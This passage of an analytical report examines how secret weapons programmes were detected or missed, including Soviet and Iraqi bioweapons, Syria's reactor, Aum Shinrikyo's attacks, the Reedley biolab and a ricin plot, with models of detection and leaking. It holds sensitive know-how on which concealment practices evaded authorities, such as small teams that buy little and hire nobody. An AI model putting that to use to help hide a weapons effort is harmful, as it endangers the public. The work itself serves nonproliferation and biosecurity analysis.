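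The barite undermined what Syria told inspectors, though it did not lead them to the site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes from such cases that rules requiring a government to report its activities are useful even when it lies, because they force it to tell more detailed lies, which others can check against invoices and photographs. Iran, for example, told the IAEA that nothing had happened at a certain location during a certain period, and commercial satellite images contradicted it.

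The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, Iran and North Korea, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it learned of them while using special powers it received after the Gulf War. It has never found such a facility mainly through its routine inspections. Iran disclosed one enrichment plant itself, but reportedly only after discovering that Western intelligence agencies already knew about it.

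Routine inspections concentrate on declared sites. For the most sensitive material there, inspectors aim for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion. Nobody has set a comparable target for finding secret sites. Inspectors may request a "special inspection" of an undeclared location, but rarely do so without credible evidence of a violation. They did not conduct one after the bombing in Syria.

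Intelligence agencies have published little about how they find hidden nuclear sites, so it is hard to say which methods matter most. The available reports point to spies, trade monitoring, satellite images and open sources, but an agency may publicly credit satellite images to protect a spy.

### The value of each source

Defectors have revealed the most about biological programmes. Koblentz argues that only knowledgeable insiders can explain what a government intends to do with equipment that also has peaceful uses. Defectors still have to convince their interviewers. When Alibek described the Soviet work on altered pathogens, a senior American scientist dismissed it as "sheer fantasy", and officials began to accept the account only after a veteran of the old US weapons programme joined the interviews. Serguei Popov, another Soviet weapons scientist, waited eight years after reaching America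 for an intelligence debriefing. Governments that believe a defector may still be unable to persuade their allies, because they want to keep the evidence secret.

An accident can expose a secret programme even if no one involved is willing to talk, but the government controls the scene and can dispute the cause for years. After Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, Russian diplomats went back to blaming contaminated meat.

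In archival work described in an article for Good Authority, nuclear security researcher Alex Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies were less accurate about nuclear programmes that relied heavily on imports, even though purchases leave records in other countries. British and American agencies, for example, had watched A. Q. Khan buying equipment early in his career and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. In Iraq and Syria, purchasing records became most useful once inspectors could show them to an official and ask for an explanation.

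### Why biology leaves little to see from above

Nuclear programmes leave physical traces that are hard to hide. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth. Facilities give off heat, so an analyst may notice a roof where snow never settles.

A biological weapons plant uses dual-use equipment and can look like any other industrial building. At Stepnogorsk, one of the largest Soviet production sites, storage bunkers were visible from above, but nothing outside the main buildings revealed the huge weapons factories inside. An analyst would also have had to find the site in more than eight million square miles of Soviet territory. Koblentz adds that a modern programme doesn't need large dedicated plants or stockpiles, so there may be nothing incriminating to photograph.

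Analysts can also misread a site because they expect it to resemble their own country's sites. Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea, was the Soviet Union's main open-air test site for biological weapons. German wartime files had linked it to biological testing, and by 1957 American aerial photographs showed military buildings and apparent test grids there. A US report in 1965 still declined to call it a biological weapons test site, partly because the grids looked small beside American ones and the airstrip was too basic. As late as 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency listed the island only as a "candidate".

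People who have been inside a building can correct mistakes in interpreting photographs of it. American photo interpreters at first objected when UNSCOM's findings contradicted their analysis. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, arranged for inspectors and interpreters to study the pictures together, and the interpretations improved.

Some researchers have looked for indirect signs because they cannot rely on images. *Good Bugs, Bad Bugs* (Moodie, Loeb and colleagues, 2008) proposes eight indicators of a secret biological programme, including a known chemical or nuclear weapons programme, the number of high-containment laboratories, more trained scientists than available jobs, and few publications for the number of scientists. Some of these would have pointed towards Iraq, which was openly using chemical weapons in the 1980s, and the missing publications fit the Soviet pattern of secrecy. But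 most rich countries meet another of the indicators, a sophisticated biotechnology industry. Moodie and colleagues accept that the indicators cannot prove anything and want analysts to use them to decide where to look more closely.

### How often intelligence agencies are right

Researchers have measured the accuracy of intelligence on nuclear programmes, though mostly for the Cold War. Bollfrass compared American, British, and East and West German assessments, and reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. When agencies erred, they usually thought a country was less advanced than it was. Since the 1960s, such underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

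Miller (2021), a political scientist and not one of the journalists who revealed BACCHUS, studied the narrower question of how accurately American assessments judged whether foreign countries intended to seek nuclear weapons. The study covered nearly 200 assessments from 1957 to 1966, and close to 80 percent of those that Miller could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, an improvement Miller attributes to learning from early failures.

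These success rates are weaker evidence that agencies can detect secret programmes than they seem, because few countries are trying to build nuclear weapons at any time. An analyst who always answered "no" would usually be right but would miss every real programme. A better measure would be the share of real programmes that agencies recognised, and how long it took to recognise them.

Bollfrass also found that agencies were less accurate about large and complex programmes, and that collecting more information about them did not seem to make up for this. Agencies were more accurate where the IAEA had stricter inspection rights. This suggests that routine inspections help even when inspectors do not find a secret site, perhaps because inspections force a government to keep its hidden work separate from everything inspectors can see.

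A civilian nuclear industry may expose a weapons programme in a similar way. In the 1970s Victor Gilinsky, a US nuclear regulator, called nuclear energy programmes the quickest and least risky route to a bomb. Miller (2022) examined the historical record in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* and found that an energy programme gives a country more technical capacity, but also makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected and to come under foreign pressure.

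There is much less evidence on delays in detection. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 sensitive nuclear plants built between 1939 and 2012 and marks those that governments may have built in secret. Adding the date when outsiders first identified each of these plants would give a proper measure of delay. For now, the three cases above give only a rough idea.

| Programme | Start | First specific evidence abroad | Confirmation | Years from start to confirmation |
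|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological (expanded programme) | 1971 | 1980, from informants on Sverdlovsk | 1992, Yeltsin's admission | 21 |
| Iraqi biological | 1983 | 1989, Salman Pak identified | 1995, Iraq's admission | 12 |
| Syrian reactor | By 2002, first known barite purchases | By 2007 | 2011, IAEA's conclusion | At least 9 |

In all three cases, foreign agencies had a specific lead years before anyone could confirm the programme. The table leaves out any programme that nobody has found, so typical delays could be longer than these.

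### The false alarm over Iraq

In 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. They described seven mobile production units, one on rails and six on trucks. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, emphasised these units when arguing for war at the United Nations. After the invasion, American investigators found no credible evidence of mobile production and confirmed that Iraq had no active biological weapons programme.

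A US presidential commission found that the claim about mobile units rested on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. A British government dossier also relied on a single uncorroborated source for its claim that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. Defectors provided the best evidence about the Soviet programme, but in that case Western governments could compare several insiders' accounts and visit the sites. UN inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998 and did not return until late 2002, so for four years nobody could check such claims on site.

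Technical evidence was just as easy to misread. Iraq had tried to buy specialised aluminium tubes, and the Bush administration claimed they were suitable only for enriching uranium. According to the Wilson Center, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes matched earlier Iraqi centrifuge designs. Department of Energy experts, who knew far more about enrichment, correctly thought the tubes were better suited to another use. In 2003 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency also called two trailers found in Iraq the strongest evidence yet of a hidden biological programme. Engineers and British specialists disputed this, and the leading alternative explanation was that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons.

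Bollfrass treats the 2003 overestimate of Iraq as a major exception in the nuclear record. A study of suspected countries, cited by Paxton and Yassif, suggests that false alarms are more common in biology. Agencies had badly underestimated Iraq in 1991, which may have made analysts more willing to believe the worst, but it does not excuse them for relying on one unverified witness.

### A model of hiding and finding

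New technology could help governments hide nuclear work or help other governments find it. Allison and Herzog (2025) built a mathematical model of this contest in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Secret programmes benefit from 3D printing, simulation software and AI models that supply expertise, while better satellites, new sensors and AI that searches images and trade records help to detect them.

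The model gives each side a score. P is the ability to build and conceal a weapon, D is the ability to detect the attempt, and the difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI = P − D

P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. The units are arbitrary, but Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect a general view that detection currently has a clear lead.

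P then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because even a very well-advised builder needs materials and time. D rises in steps, by five points in year 3 and four in year 7. The steps reflect how governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, as when the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991 led to wider inspection rights. The index determines the chance that a secret attempt is detected:

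chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

When the two sides are level, the chance of detection is 55 percent. A 10-point lead for the hider reduces it to about 12 percent, and it never falls below 10 percent, because a leak or a mistake is always possible.

Allison and Herzog assume that some state makes a secret attempt about once every 20 years. They multiply that rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over a decade. In their slowest scenario, P initially doubles about every three years and overtakes D after just over six years. Almost all of the decade's risk comes after that point.

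They also test a "moonshot" programme of three larger and earlier detection upgrades. Another variant adds opportunism, meaning that states make up to four times as many attempts once the hider has a large lead. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years.

| Initial doubling time of P | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
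|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly removes the risk in the slowest scenario and halves it in the middle one. In the fastest scenario, the hider gains the advantage within a few years whatever the detecting side does. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should invest early in detection but, if the technology advances very quickly, put more effort into controlling its spread and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

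The percentages depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Allison and Herzog say that the model is not a forecast, and they leave out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. Their attempt rate is partly based on four secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, two of which began before that year. This count leaves out any programmes that remain hidden, so the true rate could be higher.

The starting point also looks too favourable to detection. The formula gives a secret programme less than a one in 100,000 chance of escaping detection when the index is −30. Allison and Herzog say they set the formula to match the IAEA's 90 percent detection goal, but it gives 90 percent only when detectors lead by about five points. That goal applies to material taken from declared sites, whereas Syria built its reactor at an undeclared one. The model also does not measure delay, so finding a programme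 in its ninth year counts as the same success as finding it in its first.

Allison and Herzog report a sensitivity test in which raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the expected number of undetected programmes in the fastest scenarios. By their formula, the cut would be only about 6 percent. This discrepancy weakens their advice that raising the minimum is among the most effective steps available.

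A deeper problem is that P combines the ability to build a weapon with the ability to hide one. The Nth Country Experiment suggested that designing a bomb takes far fewer people than making its plutonium. An AI model that replaced the designers would leave the plutonium plant as visible as before. The ceiling on P accounts for this only crudely. The fastest scenario is convincing only if new technology also shrinks or disguises the production of nuclear material.

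NTI's *Signals in the Noise* is more optimistic about detection. It recommends applying machine learning to large amounts of public data and suggests that evading detection may one day be impossible. Bollfrass's results are a reason for caution, since agencies had more information about the largest nuclear programmes but judged them less accurately than small ones.

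## What has given individuals and small groups away?

Small actors have mostly been discovered through people who were not looking for weapons, such as neighbours who complained about a smell or a customer who sued over faulty goods. These people often noticed something strange months or years before anyone understood it. Some of the longest delays came after the authorities had the clue.

### Aum Shinrikyo

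Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. It grew into a doomsday cult with about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts about two dozen properties in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Members' donations supplied much of the cult's money, and it also ran businesses such as computer shops. It spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which it won almost no votes, and was willing to spend millions more on unconventional weapons.

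Front companies bought chemicals and equipment for the cult, so suppliers dealt with what looked like an ordinary business. The cult also made more unusual purchases, including land in Australia to prospect for uranium and a military transport helicopter from the former Soviet Union. A religious group can't hide such purchases among thousands of similar ones, as a defence ministry can. Even so, no government connected them in time to stop the cult's attacks.

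Few members could have revealed much. According to Bleek, about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle personally carried out the killings and attacks. Ordinary members staffed the production buildings, probably often without knowing what they were making, much like most Biopreparat recruits in the Soviet Union. The cult members who did know had committed crimes together and could not easily leave.

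The crimes began in late 1988, when a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual and Asahara had the body secretly burned. Early the next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave the cult. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the worried families of members, and his wife and one-year-old son.

The families had organised, hired a lawyer and made their complaints public, as community oversight requires. After the Sakamotos vanished, colleagues suspected the cult at once, and someone had dropped an Aum badge in the family's home. The police still treated the case as a disappearance and did not find the bodies until 1995.

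### Attacks that nobody noticed

After the election defeat, Asahara decided to bring about the apocalypse that the cult had been predicting. In 1990 its members produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that they believed contained botulinum toxin. They released it near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. Bleek takes the estimate from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the fullest study of the cult's weapons work, and worked on its early stages.

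That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently, not knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on it. The leaders thought the arrests meant a raid was coming, so they dismantled both their chemical and their biological facilities. They did not return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992.

In 1993 the cult tried to make anthrax, but its strain was a harmless one used in vaccines. Members released the product from a cult building in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around the building. Some birds and pets apparently died, though nobody knows whether the substance killed them. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995.

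Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks escaped notice largely because they failed. In Sverdlovsk, doctors and later foreign analysts could see that patients' symptoms contradicted the official story. In Tokyo, residents noticed a bad smell, but there were no patients to examine. After the 1995 arrests, Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, and apparently nobody questioned the key members in detail about the biological work until Danzig and colleagues interviewed them. Databases of attempted attacks therefore probably miss many failures by groups that never carried out a successful attack of another kind.

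### Matsumoto and the months before Tokyo

On the night of 27 June 1994, cult members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto. Their targets were judges due to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. Seven people died soon afterwards, an eighth died in 2008, and hundreds were injured.

The police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had called for help that night and whose wife was in a coma. They found some ordinary chemicals in his house, and newspapers treated him as the likely culprit for months. A neighbour would have had good reason to hesitate to report something similar.

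In July 1994 villagers near the cult's main compound at Kamikuishiki, below Mount Fuji, complained of choking fumes. Police took soil from the area, and by November their scientists had found a residue left by sarin. The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* published the finding on 1 January 1995. The cult then destroyed most of its stock and disguised the production building as a place of worship.

At the end of February, members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya from a Tokyo street. Kariya, a notary's clerk whose sister was trying to leave the cult, died in captivity. The abduction gave the Tokyo police, by far the country's largest force, a case of their own, and they planned to raid the cult's buildings on 22 March. The leaders expected a raid, and on 20 March the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The police raided the compound two days later.

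The police had several reasons for holding back. Japan's pre-war government had persecuted religious groups, so post-war law strongly protected registered ones, and Aum had registered in 1989. Aum also answered critics with lawsuits and accusations of persecution. Each prefecture had its own police force. The Sakamotos had disappeared in one, the Matsumoto attack took place in another, and the compound was in a third, so no single force was responsible for all three.

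By the start of 1995, the authorities had largely detected the programme, but they were not legally or practically ready to act, and the cult used the delay. Japan had no law against making sarin until April 1995, and residue in the soil did not prove who had carried out the Matsumoto attack. Officers also needed protective equipment and training before they could enter a building that might contain nerve agent.

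Bleek argues that the authorities should respond firmly to a group's lesser crimes because worse may follow, and the land-fraud arrests of 1990 support this. But hindsight makes the rule look easier to apply than it is, because very few groups that commit land fraud or annoy their neighbours are making nerve agent. The murder of a lawyer's family and a soil sample containing sarin residue are much rarer signs, and the police could have treated them as urgent without raiding every unpopular religious group.

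### The Reedley laboratory

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a California farming town of about 26,000 people, noticed a green garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse that had supposedly stood empty for more than a decade. The officer, Jesalyn Harper, knocked and went in. She found freezers full of vials, about 1,000 laboratory mice, and women in white coats packing goods. Some of the vials were labeled with the names of diseases such as HIV.

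The fullest account of what followed is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Harper reported the warehouse to the county and the FBI. According to local officials, the FBI told Harper about two months later that it had closed its inquiry because it believed the building held no weapons of mass destruction.

Local officials continued investigating and returned with a warrant on 16 March 2023. They found thousands of vials and about 30 refrigerators and freezers, including a freezer labelled "Ebola". Many vials had no label, and others carried a code that officials never fully deciphered. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, later listed at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis.

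The list did not come from testing the contents. According to KFSN's *U.S. Representatives unveil illegal Reedley lab investigation report* (2023), Harper said the CDC had refused the city and county's request to identify the unlabelled samples. The committee called the agency's response unacceptable. According to Newsweek, the CDC said it "strongly disputes" the criticism.

Reporting the laboratory was expensive for the town. The office of Rep. Jim Costa, who represents Reedley in Congress, puts the cost of clearing the building at $350,000. The city and county also had to fight a $30 million lawsuit, since dismissed, over the materials they had destroyed.

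Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen who used the name David He, ran the laboratory. His company, Universal Meditech, had sold more than a million COVID-19 tests for nearly $4 million. According to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, the company imported faulty tests from China and told buyers that they were American-made and officially authorised.

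A lawsuit had produced an earlier clue than the garden hose. In mid-2022 a dissatisfied customer sued Universal Meditech and obtained a court-ordered inspection of its earlier premises in Fresno. The inspection revealed an unsanitary warehouse with an unsealed animal room, and pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Someone outside the company therefore had evidence of badly stored pathogens about six months before Harper knocked on the door. After the inspection, the company moved to nearby Reedley and changed its name. Prosecutors say Zhu was trying to escape the lawsuit, while the House committee cites a fire and a threat of eviction.

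The staff had seen even more but were unlikely to report it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Zhu deliberately hired inexperienced people who would not ask questions, including supermarket workers and phone salespeople. Some came through a public employment agency that subsidises employers. Several testified that they knew deceiving customers was wrong but feared losing their jobs and being hurt by Zhu.

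One of the workers who looked after the mice told Harper that he and his children had fallen ill around the time he was caring for them. A trained biologist would probably have understood sooner what was wrong with the laboratory and could have found another job more easily after complaining.

### The second site in Las Vegas

Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023. On 31 January 2026, police and FBI agents began searching a house in Las Vegas owned by a company connected to Zhu. They found refrigerators, vials and laboratory equipment, and arrested the property manager, Ori Solomon.

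Accounts differ on how the authorities learned of the house. According to Solomon's arrest report, as cited by Good Morning America, the tip came in early January from a former cleaner, under the pseudonym "Kelly", who told police that several people who had spent time in the house had become ill. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) instead states that officials found the laboratory after several visitors reported becoming "deathly ill".

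The Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center (SNCTC), which brings together local and federal agencies, became involved when the FBI's Las Vegas office warned it in January, according to its slides, *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026). The slides also say that the items people had described matched those from Reedley.

These could be steps in a single chain, from the cleaner to the FBI to the local agencies. But in *Illegal Reedley biolab connected to lab found at Las Vegas home* (Mannix, 2026), Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, says that officials there had known of "ties to Las Vegas" during the original investigation. If they passed that on, the federal authorities had a lead for more than two years and followed it up only after the cleaner prompted them. Otherwise, the federal authorities had no particular reason to look for what the cleaner found.

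It is also unclear whether anyone was running a laboratory there. Howell writes that Zhu apparently kept it running from custody, but SNCTC describes only an attempt to open one, with items brought from California and moved between two Las Vegas addresses in late 2023. The houses were used as short-term rentals. Zhu's lawyer told Mannix that his client had never mentioned any property in Las Vegas.

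Investigators may never fully identify the contents. In March 2026 the FBI announced that many of the materials had "significantly degraded after being stored improperly", which limited its ability to say what they had been. SNCTC reports that investigators recovered 1,266 samples and that a laboratory tested 15 of them and found influenza A and B. Local police asked for the samples back and planned further tests.

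In May 2026 a jury found Zhu guilty on all 12 counts. Eight were for wire fraud, one for conspiracy to commit wire fraud, two for distributing defective and mislabelled medical devices, and one for making a false statement to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). None concerned the biological material, as Zieba pointed out to ABC30 in *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). The defence asked for a new trial. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that the court scheduled that motion for 16 November and the sentencing for 14 December 2026.

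### Fraud or weapons work?

Howell makes the fullest case for suspicion, drawing on the House committee's research. Zhu had chaired several state-controlled companies in China that had links to the military. A Canadian court had issued a C$330 million judgment against Zhu for stealing American cattle-breeding technology. While the American companies were operating, Zhu received more than $1.3 million from Chinese banks, and investigators could not explain the payments. The committee also saw no clear reason why a seller of ready-made tests would need pathogens and genetically modified mice.

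Even so, the committee judged the laboratory "inconsistent with the operation" of a bioweapons programme, because its pathogens were unlikely to infect a city or cause mass casualties. Howell replies that a government might use milder agents to harm one politician or to strain a health system. China could do this, but that does not show that anyone at Reedley was trying to.

Prosecutors report that the FDA, the CDC and the FBI all concluded that the animal room and the pathogens were left over from Universal Meditech's failed attempt to make its own COVID-19 tests in Fresno. This would explain the mice, which a worker said were engineered to catch the COVID-19 virus. It also fits the influenza in Las Vegas, since a company developing a test for one respiratory disease would want to know whether the test also reacted to another.

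Zhu's past fits the fraud explanation too. In the early 2000s Zhu was an executive at a Canadian company that got into trouble with Canada's health regulator for similar misconduct. Recruiting through a county employment agency and inviting lawsuits by selling a million faulty tests would also have been reckless for a secret weapons programme.

The agencies went too far, however, in concluding that the pathogens "did not pose any risk to humans", because the CDC had not tested the Reedley samples before local officials destroyed them. The untested vials leave some doubt, but they are not evidence of a weapon. Howell accepts that Zhu may simply be an opportunistic criminal, and the evidence for that is much stronger than the evidence for a weapons project.

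The case is more worrying as evidence about detection. Zhu was careless and had angry customers and frightened staff, yet he kept a collection of pathogens through at least one move. A more careful operator with fewer customers would have given a code officer much less to notice. Members of Congress have since proposed bills to monitor laboratories like Zhu's.

### The Cologne ricin plot

In June 2018 German police arrested Sief Allah H., a 29-year-old Tunisian, in Cologne before he had attacked anyone. In his apartment they found 84.3 milligrams of ricin, about 3,150 castor beans, the source of the poison, and parts for a bomb, according to KSL's *Tip from public helped Germany foil ricin attack plot*.

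The authorities already had several reasons to be interested in him. In the autumn of 2017 he twice set out for Syria, probably to join Islamic State, and was stopped in Turkey both times. In December he reported his passport lost, and city officials told the police, because returning fighters sometimes replace a passport to hide its stamps. In January 2018 his wife accused him of domestic violence and said they had been arguing about how to interpret Islam, but she withdrew the complaint later that month. A member of the public also warned the domestic intelligence agency that he was probably an Islamic State sympathiser.

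None of these reports mentioned poison. The investigation became urgent after he ordered at least 1,000 castor beans from an online marketplace in May and a foreign intelligence service told Germany about the order. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of More Sophisticated IS-Inspired Attacks* says the warning came from an American service, presumably the CIA, while German security officials have also credited the British. German agencies tapped his phone and watched him around the clock until they arrested him on 12 June.

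Hans-Georg Maassen, the head of the domestic intelligence agency, said that a phone call from the public had helped to confirm the agency's suspicions. The purchase of castor beans and the reports about the suspect's beliefs were probably more useful together than apart, because gardeners also buy castor beans and most people who sympathise with an extremist group never try to make a poison.

The surveillance still missed a good deal. Investigators traced 2,100 of the beans to online orders, but two months after the arrest they did not know where he had got the rest. They also first thought he was hiding his work from his wife, but later alleged that she had let him use her payment account to buy what he needed. A Düsseldorf court sentenced him to ten years in prison in March 2020 (DW, *10 years for IS ricin attack plan*, 2020).

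### Whom lone attackers tell

Many lone attackers tell someone what they intend to do. In a 2014 study, Paul Gill and colleagues examined 119 people who had carried out or planned a terrorist attack alone. In 79 percent of cases, other people knew that the person was committed to an extremist ideology. In 64 percent, family or friends knew that the person intended to attack.

Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2017), including Gill, reached a similar conclusion in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*. They coded 55 lone attackers on 198 variables, using mostly public sources. Most were poor at keeping secrets and generally revealed their motives or capabilities months or even years before the attack.

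The percentages probably overstate how often all would-be attackers give themselves away, because the sample includes people whose plots failed when a friend called the police but leaves out those who planned in silence and then gave up. Public sources can also lead to an undercount, because a relative who knew about a plan may never admit it.

People who know about a plan do not always report it. Gill's sample includes people who went on to attack even though someone close to them knew. A friend may not believe the threat, may share the attacker's views, or may be afraid. Willingness to go to the police can also change quickly. In the Cologne case, the man's wife went to the police about his violence in January, but by May, according to prosecutors, she was helping him with his purchases.

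Terrorists also probably talk more than other small actors. They want an audience for their cause, and talking about it is often part of how they became committed. A business owner who hides a laboratory from regulators has no such motive, so a leak is more likely to come from a worker who hasn't been paid or a cheated customer than from the owner.

### Grimes's model of leaking secrets

The more people who know a secret, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) turned this idea into a formula to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could not have stayed secret. The same formula can also be used to compare state programmes with small groups.

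Grimes assumes that everyone involved is trying to keep the secret, that each person has the same small chance *p* of revealing it in any year, and that a single leak is enough to expose it. If the number of people *N* stays constant, the chance of exposure after *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year. The formula treats this as a constant yearly rate and adds it up over time.

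The original article wrongly applied its formula for groups of constant size to groups that shrink as members die or leave. Its graphs for shrinking groups showed the chance of exposure falling after some years, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In a *Correction* published five weeks later, Grimes replaced the multiplication by *t* with an integral that adds up the changing risk year by year. Results for groups of constant size stayed the same. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected version.

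The leak rate, *p*, comes from three real scandals. For each one, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50 percent by the time the secret came out, and calculated *p* from that.

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US internet surveillance programme PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
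| Flawed FBI forensic work | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

These rates follow correctly from the assumptions. Grimes uses the lowest, about four leaks per million people per year, because it is the most favorable to conspirators. The 2021 article rounds it to 0.000004 per person per year and converts it to a weekly rate.

The Soviet biological programme had about 65,000 staff, and Pasechnik defected in 1989, 16 years after Biopreparat was founded in 1973. A small group might have 30 people and work for five years. The table shows the chance of at least one leak in each case, assuming the number of people stays constant.

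| Group | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 people for 16 years | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 30 people for 5 years | 0.06% | 3.6% |

At the lowest rate, the large programme is about 1,600 times as likely to leak as the small one. On this estimate, a group of 30 could expect to keep its secret almost indefinitely. For the group to have an even chance of exposure within five years, each member would need to have about a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the secret each year, around 20 times Grimes's highest figure and 1,200 times the lowest.

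### Why real small groups leak more

Known small groups have been much less secure than this. Sief Allah H. was under surveillance within weeks of buying his beans, and inspectors entered Zhu's premises under a court order about two years after the sale of fake tests began. Part of the difference comes from how Grimes estimated the leak rate. For the PRISM case, he counted all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 had known, the same calculation would give a leak rate 100 times as high.

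The people in Grimes's examples also worked for large public institutions. The National Security Agency vets its staff, pays them reliably and can have them prosecuted for talking. A small group often has to recruit whoever is available, and may have only loyalty or fear to keep them quiet. Fear can work for a time, as it did at Universal Meditech, but it also gives people a reason to talk once they feel safe. Aum killed a member who wanted to leave, and later abducted a relative of another to get that member back, which brought in the Tokyo police.

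The largest omission, which Grimes makes deliberately, is discovery by outsiders. Outsiders can notice a garden hose, a smell or an online order without anyone in the group talking. The number of outsiders who might notice something depends on what a group does and where, so it does not shrink in proportion to the group. Thirty people in a rented warehouse still have a landlord and suppliers, and passersby can see the building. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could put its sites in closed cities and control who went near them.

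The model also makes secrets look too fragile, because it assumes that one leak ends them. The Soviet programme survived informants' reports on Sverdlovsk for more than a decade, and Aum survived complaints from families and neighbours for more than five years. A state can deny a leak or intimidate the people who repeat it. A small group is less able to do so, but it may not need to, because the first person to hear a complaint often does not know that it concerns a weapon.

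Groups that stayed hidden are missing from these cases, so small groups in general may leak less than the known ones did. A team of two or three skilled people who bought little, hired nobody and didn't want an audience would avoid most of what gave Aum, Zhu and Sief Allah H. away. Grimes's low figure might be closer to the truth for such a team.

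## Who knew about He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment, and why did nobody stop it?

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, confided in scientists, business contacts and a Nobel laureate about his attempt to create the first gene-edited babies. They were much better informed than the people who complained about Aum Shinrikyo's fumes or Universal Meditech's faulty tests, who did not know what they had found. Several of his confidants objected, but none made the experiment public. Twin girls were born in October 2018, a month before the news came out.

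When scientists edit an embryo's genes, the change can reach every cell of the resulting child, including eggs or sperm. The child's descendants can then inherit the edit and any mistakes that came with it. In 2017 most scientists thought this heritable editing was too risky to try in a pregnancy. But early that year a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which He Jiankui later insisted he had met.

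### From recruitment to announcement

Journalist Jon Cohen reconstructed the case in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, published in Science in 2019. He Jiankui trained at Rice University and Stanford, then joined the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen in 2012. He founded a DNA-sequencing company, Direct Genomics, with a reported $6 million from a city scheme to attract researchers, and the company helped make him rich. According to *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, a 2019 article on embryo research law, he paid for the embryo experiment himself, so he did not have to convince an outside funder.

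| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | At a small meeting in California, he calls it "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems |
| 7 March 2017 | He applies to a private Shenzhen hospital for ethics approval |
| 10 June 2017 | The first two couples discuss the consent forms and agree to take part; six more follow |
| January 2018 | After a first embryo transfer fails, he seeks advice at Stanford |
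| April 2018 | He tells several contacts that a woman is pregnant |
| October 2018 | The twins are born |
| 26 November 2018 | Journalists break the story |
| 28 November 2018 | At a summit in Hong Kong, he reveals a second pregnancy |

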